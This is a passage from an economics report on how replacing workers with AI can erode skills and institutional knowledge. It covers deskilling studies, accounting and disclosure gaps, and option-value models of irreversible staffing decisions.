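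These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so losing a fifth of their detection rate within months would be remarkably fast. But in a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex could not correct. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

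The details give further reason for caution. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the decline. Their combined detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and part of that high starting figure may have been luck. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since similar tools raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomized trials, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

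Critics also point out that other measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is only partly right, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, much like the main measure. That number varied too much between patients for the study to rule out chance, however, and the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change.

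A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
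|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for patient differences, neither group's unaided detection differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a moderate decline but not one as large as the Polish study found. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors were gaining practice throughout, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

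Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and may have become less attentive without losing any ability. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect could fade once people stop using the AI. For a firm, lapsed attention is much cheaper to fix than lost skill. Lapsed attention is still a problem for oversight, because people check AI output while the AI is in use.

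Evidence from cancer treatment covers a longer period but is less conclusive. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. Within months, however, a planner who used to draft three or four alternatives by hand often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven specialist planners admitted they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they could, but it took them longer than it used to.

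The study had no comparison group and relied mainly on self-reports. It is more useful as evidence of what managers could see. Plan quality stayed within acceptable limits, and one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. This is the masking Rohde describes, and it began within the first year.

### People who are still learning

Beginners can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors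 and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average.

The result depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. But the times suggest how a firm could end up with untrained staff. A supervisor who measures speed would prefer the first group, and would see the difference in knowledge only when someone had to correct the AI's code.

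The experiment gave programmers a single session and measured their learning within minutes. The AI tool was a 2024 model that answers questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn less with tools that write code on their own, since they would spend less time working out what to ask. They did not test whether the programmers would have caught up after a month on the job.

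### How firms forget

Economists measured forgetting in firms long before AI, using a simple rule for the experience that a workplace builds up by producing things:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + last month's output

λ is the share of its experience that a firm keeps from one month to the next, so a firm with a λ of 1 loses none. With a λ of 0.96, it loses 4% each month and has to keep producing to replace it. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best explains how many hours of labor each unit takes.

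Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied this to Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner, where the labor needed per aircraft rose again after output fell. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built cargo ships in the Second World War. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, studied pizza franchises. The table shows what their estimates imply for a workplace that stops producing.

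| Workplace | Experience lost | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft factory | 4% a month | 61% | 38% |
| Wartime shipyards | 25% a month | 3% | 0.1% |
| Pizza franchises | 17% a week | Almost none | Almost none |

Losing experience raises costs less than proportionally. If labor per unit falls by 20% each time experience doubles, a common pattern in manufacturing, then a factory with 38% of its experience left needs about 37% more labor per unit. By the same arithmetic, the shipyards would need about nine times as much after a two-year stop. That is hard to believe, and it extrapolates far beyond the data, because those yards never stopped for two years. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-examined the shipyards with better data and found that they forgot much more slowly, at a few percent a month. The aircraft figure is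 therefore the more plausible guide.

Aircraft production is still only a rough guide to office work. An aircraft factory depends on coordination and frequent repetition, and its experience can be measured by the hours it takes to build each plane. Nobody has a comparable figure for how well an insurer remembers why it worded a policy as it did. Such knowledge may disappear suddenly rather than fade. If only one assessor knows the reason, the firm loses that knowledge when she leaves, although it may not discover this until a dispute arises years later.

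### The supply of future experts

A firm can also keep all its experienced staff but employ too few young workers to replace them later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track American employment using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They find no widespread job loss from AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind employment in less exposed ones since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimate that the gap had reached 19% by mid-2026, up from about 16% in an earlier version of the paper. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

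The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed jobs. If young people's employment in those jobs had grown from 100 to 110, their employment in the most exposed jobs would be about 89. The comparison does not show that AI caused the difference, and Chandar describes the results as "Correlations, not causal" in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (2026).

Interest rates are another possible explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap cut back. Programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so the end of a hiring boom could look like an effect of AI. The first version of the payroll study compared occupations within the same firm and month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's young workers equally, but not of one that leads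 a firm to stop hiring junior programmers in particular. The AI explanation also has a timing problem, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates.

Studies disagree about whether juniors have suffered most. Rost and Stephany (2026) review several in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*. In Germany, the link between AI exposure and youth employment is statistically insignificant after researchers account for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause of weaker youth employment. Across 110 economies, job advertisements in exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT, but the drop was not significantly larger for juniors than for seniors. The gap in the American payroll data is growing, which makes it harder to attribute to the 2022 rise in interest rates, but AI's share of it remains unknown.

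In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment on how managers at 1,435 German firms choose between AI and junior staff. They asked the managers to imagine a lasting need for more capacity in work that beginners usually do. A randomly chosen half read that the work was standardized, such as maintaining data or doing simple research. The others read that it required professional judgment and knowledge of the context. All then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

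The average rating was about 3.2 for standardized work and 0.54 points lower for judgment-heavy work. Managers rated the importance of human review of the AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 for standardized work and slightly higher for judgment-heavy work. They evidently do not regard all junior work as replaceable. But beginners have traditionally learned judgment by doing routine tasks, so managers who automate only those tasks may still end up with nobody ready for the harder ones.

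Before reading the scenario, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect. For junior staff, 31% expected a decrease and 5.5% an increase, compared with 25% and 10% for experienced staff. Among managers at firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 42% thought AI would reduce junior hiring, compared with 28.5% at firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Pressure for quick savings could explain that difference, but a shrinking firm needs fewer recruits with or without AI.

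The experiment did not vary managers' horizons. Rost and Stephany had planned to ask managers before the scenario how important beginners were to the firm's supply of future talent, but they moved the question to after it because it might have led managers to think about long-term consequences. Asking it first for a random half of managers would show whether managers neglect those consequences only because nobody mentions them. If so, that would point to misjudgment more than to short horizons.

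### Whether firms can avoid the losses

Some of these skills may no longer be worth keeping. If AI always detected adenomas better than doctors and never failed, nobody would need to know how well doctors do without it. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people could understand code and find faults in it, but left code writing out of their quiz, partly because an AI query can easily fix syntax errors. As AI gets better at finding its own faults, those abilities may lose value too, though a firm's unwritten knowledge should keep its value longer.

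AI can preserve some of that knowledge, however. Brookings describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which an AI system learned from the most productive agents and passed on what they did. Novice and low-skilled agents became 34% more productive, while the most experienced gained little. A firm could keep part of what its experts know by recording their work before they leave, though a manager in a hurry may skip this step. But the system in the study learned from agents who were still dealing with customers. If the product changes after the experts have gone, the system has no new examples to learn from. It also captures what experts did more easily than why they did it.

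Regular practice may be the cheapest way to maintain the skills of staff who remain. One of the radiation specialists made at least one plan a week without AI. If a planner makes ten plans a week and AI saves 15% of the time on each, doing one by hand adds less than 2% to the week's planning time. Another specialist had the team guess the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Both specialists started these habits on their own. When a colleague argued for official practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The hospital passed up a safeguard that would have taken very little staff time, either from impatience or because it saw no problem in its figures.

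### Which losses arrive before the manager leaves

For a manager with three years left, the losses fall on both sides of her departure.

| Loss | When it begins | When the firm is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining staff pay less attention or get slower without AI | Within months | When the AI fails, which could be any time |
| Beginners learn less | From their first tasks | When they have to supervise or work alone, often after she leaves |
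| Dismissed staff take unwritten knowledge with them | Immediately | When an unusual case arises, possibly years later |
| The firm stops hiring juniors | Immediately | When senior staff retire or resign, after she leaves |

The decline in skill among remaining staff starts early enough to affect the manager who adopted AI, and it may not last, according to the Norwegian trial. It therefore gives little support to the claim that short horizons cause lasting damage. The loss of junior staff fits that claim much better. Brookings reports that firms adopting AI have reduced junior employment mainly by not hiring, which also avoids severance pay. It estimates that the resulting shortage of senior staff who know the firm's clients and history appears about 15 years later.

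But a delay that long also makes the loss matter less to patient owners. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar lost in 15 years counts as about 32 cents today. Owners may also hope to hire experts trained elsewhere, but that works only as long as other firms keep training them.

Formal models such as Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong's *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) show that fading skill can cancel the gains from AI, but whether managers and owners would disagree about that loss depends on how fast skill fades. In the hand-worked version of Caosun and Aral's model, the three-year manager and an owner who discounts at 10% weigh lost skill most differently when skill fades by about 17% a year. At the aircraft factory's rate of 39% a year, the difference is about a fifth smaller. At the original shipyard estimate, it is four fifths smaller, because the manager would still be in her job when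 most of the damage arrived.

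## What company accounts leave out when staff are replaced

Under accounting rules, a firm that scraps a machine must record a loss for any value the machine still had on the books, but when it dismisses the only person who understands its old contracts, it records her severance pay and no loss for what she knew. This helps a manager who replaces staff to report a saving without reporting the lost knowledge as a cost.

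### How the rules treat people and software

IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, lets a firm count something without physical form as an asset only if the firm controls the benefits it will bring. Skilled employees usually fail this test because they can resign. The firm has "insufficient control over the expected future economic benefits" of their expertise and training, according to IFRS Community's *Recognition and Cost of Intangible Assets (IAS 38)*. When a football club buys a player, it can list him as an asset because his registration stops him from playing for another club, but an insurer has no comparable control over its claims assessors.

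US rules have the same effect, even when one company buys another and must list what it acquired. The buyer lists an intangible asset separately if it rests on a contract or other legal right, or if the buyer could sell it apart from the business, according to Deloitte's *4.10 Intangible Assets*. A trained team meets neither condition, and RSM's *A Guide to Accounting for Business Combinations* confirms that the buyer records no asset for the workforce. Aranca's *Goodwill Vs Identifiable Intangible Assets in Business Combinations* explains that the team's value ends up in goodwill, the part of the price that the buyer cannot assign to anything in particular. If the buyer later dismisses the team, it writes goodwill down only if that part of the business has become worth less than its book value. Wage savings raise forecast profits, so the dismissals may make a write-down less likely.

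Because a trained workforce is not an asset in company accounts, firms usually deduct wages and training from profit immediately. They can record some software as an asset and spread its cost over the years they use it. Under IAS 38, a firm may do this with software it has developed itself if it meets strict conditions, but it must always expense staff training, according to PastPaperHero's exam guide *Intangible Assets and R and D*. US rules also let firms spread much of the cost of building software for their own use, including programmers' pay.

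Suppose a company with 100 million shares spends $5 million building an AI system that it will use for five years. Its earnings fall by one cent per share in each of those years. If it spends the $5 million training its assessors instead, earnings fall by five cents per share this year, even if the training stays useful just as long. A company that rents its AI for a yearly fee doesn't get this advantage, because it normally expenses the fee.

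Accounting rules don't let companies list staff training as an asset, because outsiders cannot check a manager's estimate of what her staff know. If she could list it, she could raise reported profit by calling a useless seminar an investment. The rules prevent this, but they also make a real investment in people look like an ordinary running cost.

### Fifty employees and five cents a share

Suppose the same company replaces 50 employees, each costing $120,000 a year, with an AI system licensed for $1 million a year. The employees leave on the first day of the year, and the company pays them a total of $1.5 million in severance.

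| Change before tax | First quarter | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +$1.5m | +$6m | +$6m |
| AI license | −$0.25m | −$1m | −$1m |
| Severance | −$1.5m | −$1.5m | $0 |
| Official earnings per share | −0.25 cents | +3.5 cents | +5 cents |
| Adjusted earnings per share | +1.25 cents | +5 cents | +5 cents |
| Entry for lost know-how | None | None | None |

Many companies publish "adjusted" earnings alongside the official figure. These leave out costs that management considers unusual, which often include severance, and analysts' forecasts usually leave out the same costs. Severance is therefore less of a deterrent than it appears from the official figures when a manager considers cutting staff just before a target. In the example, official earnings for the first quarter fall slightly while adjusted earnings rise by 1.25 cents, enough for many companies that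 would have narrowly missed their target to meet it.

US-listed companies must show how they get from official to adjusted earnings, so a careful investor can find severance left out of the adjusted figure and deduct it. Neither figure includes lost know-how, so she cannot make the same correction for that. If the firm later makes expensive mistakes, accountants record them as larger payouts, legal fees or consultants' bills in the year they occur, and nothing in the accounts links them to the dismissals.

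Replacing staff can raise a company's market value by much more than it saves each year. If the company pays 21% tax and investors value it at 20 times its yearly earnings, a $5 million annual saving that they expect to last adds about $79 million to its market value. But if lost know-how costs the company $5 million a year from the fourth year on, it gains only three years of savings, worth about $12 million after tax, minus severance. An executive who sells shares in the second year benefits from the higher valuation before those losses begin.

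Listing know-how as an asset would be of limited help. If the company had to write off $4 million of past training when it dismissed the 50 people, management would probably exclude the write-off from adjusted earnings as well. Investors would still see a bigger adjusted profit, but they would also see the $4 million figure and could ask about it.

### Whether investors see through the accounts

Investors could correct for the missing entry themselves, and economists have tested this by building their own measures of what the accounts omit. In *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou (2013) estimate organization capital, the productive capacity that is specific to a firm and depends on its key people. They treat selling, general and administrative spending as an investment in it. Each year they add the firm's spending to a running total that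 loses 15% a year. For a firm that always spends $100 million a year, the total would be about $667 million.

Firms with more organization capital for their size earned annual stock returns 4.6 percentage points higher than firms with less. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou explain the difference as compensation for risk. Key people can leave when better opportunities arise and take part of the firm's value with them, so investors pay less for the shares and earn more on average. If this explanation is right, investors know that organization capital exists and how fragile it is.

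The measure has limited use for judging AI replacement. If the company in the example recorded the 50 salaries and the license as administrative costs, its yearly spending would fall by $5 million and its estimated organization capital would slowly decline by about $33 million. The decline would be the same whether the 50 employees were its best experts or had too little to do. If the company spent the whole saving on more AI, the estimate would not change.

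Edmans (2011) found less reassuring evidence in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, which follows the companies on a list of the 100 best places to work in America. From 1984 to 2009, their shares earned 3.5% a year more than their exposure to common risks would predict, and 2.1% a year more than their industries. Their profits also tended to exceed analysts' forecasts. The list was public, but investors apparently undervalued employee satisfaction until the profits arrived.

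If Edmans is right, the problem is worse than in Stein's model, where investors cannot see what each manager gives up but allow correctly for the average. Investors who undervalue good staff on average will overpay for the savings from dismissing them. However, employee satisfaction differs from institutional knowledge, and well-run firms may have both happy workers and other strengths that the risk adjustment misses. Both studies find higher returns, but in one these reflect a risk that investors recognize, and in the other an asset that they overlook. Neither study covers what happens to share prices when firms dismiss people who hold important knowledge.

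### A model of immediate savings and late losses

Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* traces how the savings and losses could develop over decades. It extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the model, juniors in 2022 do the half of the work that written procedures cover, and seniors do the half that needs tacit knowledge. AI raises juniors' output by 49% and seniors' by 19%, so the firm needs fewer people, especially juniors. As the supplier improves its AI, juniors using it also take over some of the seniors' work.

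Juniors become seniors only through unaided practice on work that AI cannot yet do. By 2035 the firm trains new seniors at 36% of the old rate, too slowly to replace the 5% of seniors who retire each year. The firm starts with more seniors than it needs, so it loses no output until 2032. Catrinescu calculates that it leaves 1.5% of its work undone in 2035 and 9% in 2050.

For a team that had ten seniors and about fourteen juniors in 2022, the baseline gives these results.

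| | 2022 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage bill, including AI | €1.74m | €1.38m |
| Value of work left undone | €0 | €26,000 |
| Senior capacity for work AI cannot do | 100% | 59% |
| Years of practice to turn a typical junior into a senior | 4.9 | 9.0 |

The accounts would include the first row directly and the second indirectly, as lost sales. They would omit the last two rows, although those determine how well the firm could cope if new regulations or products made its AI less useful. For a manager with a three-year horizon, who discounts at 33%, the savings are worth more than 14 times the lost output.

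These model outputs rest on assumed rates. No published data show how fast AI suppliers turn tacit knowledge into something their systems can use, or how much of a firm's tacit work is unique to it. Catrinescu assumes that 40% is unique. Varying that share from 10% to 80% moves the 2035 loss from zero to 7.6% of the firm's work, and across all the scenarios the 2050 loss ranges from 1.5% to about 26%. In the model, the number of seniors also falls by 7% to 14% by mid-2026, whereas payroll data show employment of experienced workers flat or rising in the same occupations. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms holding on to staff. The model partly accounts for firms holding on to staff, because the firm lets surplus seniors go only gradually, but it leaves out growth in demand.

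The baseline is also weaker evidence of short-termism than the late losses make it look. The 9% of work left undone in 2050 would cost the team about €158,000 a year if valued the same way as in the table, less than half of what it was already saving in 2035. Even patient owners would therefore gain on everything priced in the model. Catrinescu notes that the work left undone is probably worth more than average, so this figure probably understates the loss. But the case against replacement depends mostly on the last two rows, which have no price.

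The firm could protect its supply of experts by giving juniors a fifth of the work that AI cannot do and having them do it unaided. It would then lose 4.7% of its work in 2050 instead of 9.1%. But because juniors perform worse, it would lose 4.1% of its work in 2035, against 1.5% without the program. Catrinescu expects a manager judged on current output to refuse, because this loss would show up immediately. Owners with a high discount rate might also refuse.

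### What companies must disclose

Disclosure rules could give investors some of what the balance sheet omits. Until 2020, the only number US-listed companies had to report about their staff was how many people they employed, according to the consultancy Pearl Meyer. In August 2020 the SEC voted three to two to also require companies to disclose any "human capital measures or objectives" they focus on in managing the business, if material to understanding it. One of the dissenting commissioners would have supported the rule if it had included "simple, commonly kept metrics" such as staff turnover and workforce expenses. The chairman, Jay Clayton, replied that fixed metrics would not capture the differences between companies.

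Companies have mostly chosen to reveal little about their workforces. *Four Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (2024), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, found that only 19% of the S&P 100, a group of the largest US-listed companies, gave a staff turnover rate. The firm's *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (2026) found that 85% of the group shortened what they wrote about their workforce in 2025, usually at least in part by cutting passages on diversity. The SEC had been planning stricter disclosure rules since 2021 but dropped them from its agenda in 2025.

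The 2020 rule may not last. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the set of disclosure rules that includes it (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In July 2026 the agency planned to propose changes in the fall, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*. The law firm BCLP names human capital disclosure as a possible target in *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* (2026). The proposal the SEC published on November 13, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), covers executive pay and would not amend the human capital rule.

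The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, adopted a newer rule in November 2024 that will require public companies to split up the expense lines in their income statements. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains that if a line includes employee compensation, the company will have to show that amount separately in the notes. Companies whose financial year matches the calendar year must comply from their annual reports for 2027 and their quarterly reports for 2028, according to PwC's *Disaggregated Expense Disclosure Requirements*. Private companies are exempt.

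In the 50-employee example, investors could see compensation fall by $6 million while other costs rose by $1 million. They would know that the company was spending less on people, but not whether those people were hard to replace. If the company replaced one veteran earning $150,000 with two beginners earning $75,000 each, the compensation figure would not change.

### Whether internal budgets can fill the gap

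Managers can keep internal records of who knows what, test how well staff work without AI and set aside money for training. If they do, an omission in the annual report need not distort their decisions.

Catrinescu proposes three measures: how much unaided practice juniors get on work AI cannot do, how much senior time is available for that work, and how long the firm would need to train a new senior. A firm could calculate all three from work records and skill tests. Catrinescu says "none is currently computed" but cites no survey of firms' internal reports, so some firms may already track something similar.

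Tracking ordinary errors would be cheap. Suppose the company in the example keeps five of its 50 employees to redo a random sample of the AI's cases by hand. They cost $600,000 a year, which reduces the gain from 5 cents per share to 4.4. If each checks four cases a day for 220 days, they cover 4,400 cases a year. If the AI's error rate rose from 2% to 4%, they would expect to find 176 errors instead of 88, and the company would be very likely to notice the increase.

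Rare cases are much harder to monitor. A type of dispute that arises once in 10,000 cases has only about a one in three chance of appearing in the year's sample. The five reviewers would also have to recognize it, and the person who knew why the company worded a contract oddly may be among the 45 who left. Managers can include knowledge they know they need in an internal budget, but they often notice institutional knowledge only when someone needs it and it is gone.

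Managers with good internal figures still face pressure to ignore them. The finance executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed in 2003 had the full internal calculation for a worthwhile project, but were much less likely to go ahead if it would make the company miss its earnings target. A manager who expects to leave before the losses arrive also has little reason to keep such records, and under the 2020 rule the company does not have to disclose a measure she does not use. The board could order the records itself and assign the tests to someone other than the manager who made the cuts.

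## The cost of decisions that are hard to reverse

Tests that show an AI system getting worse are of limited use to a firm that no longer employs anyone who could take the work back. Keeping those people costs money, and real options theory offers a way to work out how much is worth paying, because it treats the chance to postpone a decision as an asset with its own value.

### When a profitable plan is premature

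The idea arose partly from disputes over wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop land whose future value is uncertain. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but if she clears it now, she cannot have it back next year. Preserving the forest therefore has extra value if she can learn something by waiting. The OECD lists the same three conditions for this extra value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

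Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applied this reasoning to companies. In his example, a firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but from next year they will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, the factory has a net present value of $300, so under the usual business school rule the firm should build it. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the plan is worth $386. The firm loses a year of sales by waiting, but avoids spending $800 on a factory that would be worth only $550 if the price fell. The $86 difference between the two plans is the option value of waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this approach, which Pindyck later developed in a book with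 Avinash Dixit, is mathematically equivalent to the earlier one about land.

The effect can be large. Suppose a project's value moves unpredictably by about 20% a year, the project pays out 4% of its value each year, and the interest rate is also 4%. Under Pindyck's formula, the firm should then wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

A firm that dismisses a team faces the same problem, except that it may be unable to rebuild the team. Suppose an insurer can replace 40 claims assessors with AI today and save $4 million this year. At the end of the year it will learn whether the AI can handle difficult claims. There is a 60% chance that it can, which would make the replacement worth another $30 million, and a 40% chance that it cannot, in which case the insurer loses $25 million. The owners discount at 8%.

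| | Dismiss the team now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Saving this year | +$4.0m | $0 |
| AI proves adequate (60% of $30m, discounted) | +$16.7m | +$16.7m |
| AI proves inadequate (40% of $25m, discounted) | −$9.3m | $0 |
| Value today | +$11.4m | +$16.7m |

Dismissing the team now is profitable, but it is worth $5.3 million less than waiting. An insurer that checked only whether the net present value was positive would dismiss the team now if the chance of failure was below about 62%, but if it also considered waiting, that threshold would fall to about 17%.

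The $30 million does not affect the timing, because the insurer gets it either way. Bernanke (1980) derived the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. A firm should commit itself only if delay costs more than the expected loss from a mistake, which is the probability of the mistake multiplied by its size. In the example, delay costs $4 million and the expected loss is $9.3 million, so the insurer should wait even if success were worth $300 million. If it could limit its loss to less than $10.8 million by rebuilding the team, it should dismiss the team now.

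A manager who counts only this year compares $4 million with nothing, so she dismisses the team however large the later loss might be. Being unable to undo the decision does not make her more careful. A somewhat longer horizon would change her mind. The three-year manager, who discounts at 33%, would also wait, because she will probably still be there when the bad news arrives. But even a perfectly patient manager could dismiss the team too early by following the business school rule.

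The result changes if the insurer needs longer to find out whether the AI is good enough. The next table shows the results if the insurer saves $4 million in each year before it finds out and the later gain or loss stays the same.

| Years until the insurer knows | Owners (8%) | Three-year manager (33%) | Manager who counts only this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Wait | Waits | Dismisses now |
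| Two | Wait | Dismisses now | Dismisses now |
| Three | Dismiss now | Dismisses now | Dismisses now |

The three-year manager acts against the owners' interests only in the middle row. Paying the assessors for three years would cost even the owners more than waiting was worth. If the assessors cost only $2 million a year more than the AI, the manager and the owners would disagree when the answer took three or four years. A short horizon therefore does the most harm when the answer would come soon enough for the owners to wait, but too late to matter to the manager.

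### What makes a replacement hard to undo

With a limit of $10.8 million, the insurer could spend $270,000 on each of the 40 posts, including the cost of mistakes while it rebuilt the team. That is probably more than enough to hire people with general skills. According to figures from the job site Indeed that Catrinescu cites, people with more than ten years' experience were the largest group applying for entry-level jobs in the United States in May 2026. An insurer could probably find someone to assess damaged roofs.

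Knowledge specific to the firm is harder to replace. Pindyck explains that most investments are irreversible because they are useful only to one firm or industry. A company can sell a steel plant only to another steelmaker, which will not want it when demand for steel is low. An assessor's knowledge of her insurer's old policies is even more specialized. Once the team has dispersed, the insurer would have to persuade particular people to leave their new jobs, and rehiring half of them might not restore what they knew together.

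Any staff who remain may have lost practice. Some employers try to prevent this. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues. Outside help can become scarcer too. Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask each other for help, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. By July 2026 it received about 1,400, Catrinescu reports. The decline began before language models but sped up after ChatGPT appeared. The old answers are still online, but a company that wanted to return to programming without AI would find little public advice on newer tools.

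Redesigned workflows also make it harder to return to human judgment. An insurer that has rebuilt its forms, databases and controls around an AI system cannot go back just by hiring new assessors. It would have to pay for a second reorganization while still operating the AI-based workflow.

Finally, the firm may come to depend on its AI supplier. Suppose AI saves the insurer $4 million a year and rebuilding the team would cost $20 million. At an annual rate of 8%, avoiding that expense is worth $1.6 million a year, so the supplier could raise its yearly fee by up to $5.6 million before the insurer would do better to return to human assessors. An increase of that size would leave the insurer worse off than if it had never replaced them. Competing suppliers would limit such increases only if the insurer could switch between them cheaply. Banerjee and colleagues find that a firm never needs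 to go back to people, but they assume that no such increases occur.

### How reliance on AI can outlast its benefits

Dependence can persist even if no supplier exploits it. In Lambiotte's model, a worker who doesn't use AI produces output equal to her skill, which rises towards 1 with practice. A worker who uses AI produces a fixed amount regardless of her skill, and that skill fades towards zero. Workers tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

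Suppose an expert produces work worth 1 without AI and 0.6 with it. If everyone is an expert working without AI, anyone who tries it produces less, so few others follow her. But if everyone has relied on AI for a long time, a worker who gives it up starts with almost no skill, and she will usually return to AI before she has relearned enough to impress anyone. Both situations are stable, although workers in the second produce 40% less with the same technology.

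At the model's standard settings, everyone adopts AI when the value of work done with it rises above 1, but they abandon it only when that value falls below 0.32. Between these thresholds, both using AI and not using it are stable states. The gap exists because skill fades. If it didn't, everyone would abandon AI as soon as its value fell below 1. Economists call this hysteresis, which Pindyck defines as the tendency of an effect to persist well after its cause has disappeared.

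Lambiotte tested how long a temporary advantage must last to leave workers dependent on AI by raising the simulated value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 and then lowering it again. Assuming workers reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, an advantage lasting 15 weeks had no permanent effect, but one lasting 17 weeks left every simulated population dependent on AI. The advantage had to last about 37 weeks to cause dependence when skill faded at a quarter of the standard speed, and 11 weeks when it faded at four times the standard speed.

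The threshold for going back depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget. When they relearn twice as fast, it rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so good retraining makes a return easier. In one set of simulations, skill held by people working without AI had about three times as much effect in bringing others back as the same amount held by AI users. If this carries over to firms, keeping a small group that always works without AI may be a better safeguard than spreading the same amount of skill among people who use AI every day.

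Two related models also find that the move to AI can be hard to reverse because people lose skills. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption jumps when AI's benefit rises to about 92.5% of an expert's output, but collapses only when it falls to about 32.5%. In the paper's basic model, this lock-in occurs only if the effect of skill loss outweighs the drop in the value of AI-assisted work as more people produce similar things. That drop may be large in advertising, but an insurer loses nothing if its claims decisions resemble each other. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) also finds a tipping point, beyond which people's ability to adapt stays low even after they use less AI. The result reverses if the AI helps people explore and experiment instead of doing it for them.

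These models describe people who copy each other without looking ahead, and Lambiotte did not fit his to real data. Unlike the workers in his model, a manager can order everyone back to unaided work and pay for the time it takes them to relearn. Whether she would depends on how far ahead she plans. Suppose AI-assisted work is again worth 0.6 and people relearn at the rate Caosun and Aral assume, 0.3 a year. Workers who start with no skill would take about three years to match the value of AI-assisted work, and more than seven to make up for the output lost in the meantime.

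Returning to human judgment is worthwhile if κ/(δ + κ) is greater than the value of AI-assisted work, where κ is the speed of relearning and δ is the discount rate. The fraction is 0.79 for owners who discount at 8% and 0.48 for the three-year manager. The value of AI-assisted work lies between the two, so the owners would go back and the manager would stay with the AI. A short horizon can therefore stop a firm from reversing a bad replacement, even if the replacement had another cause, such as an honest mistake or a cheap introductory offer.

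### Deploying, piloting or waiting

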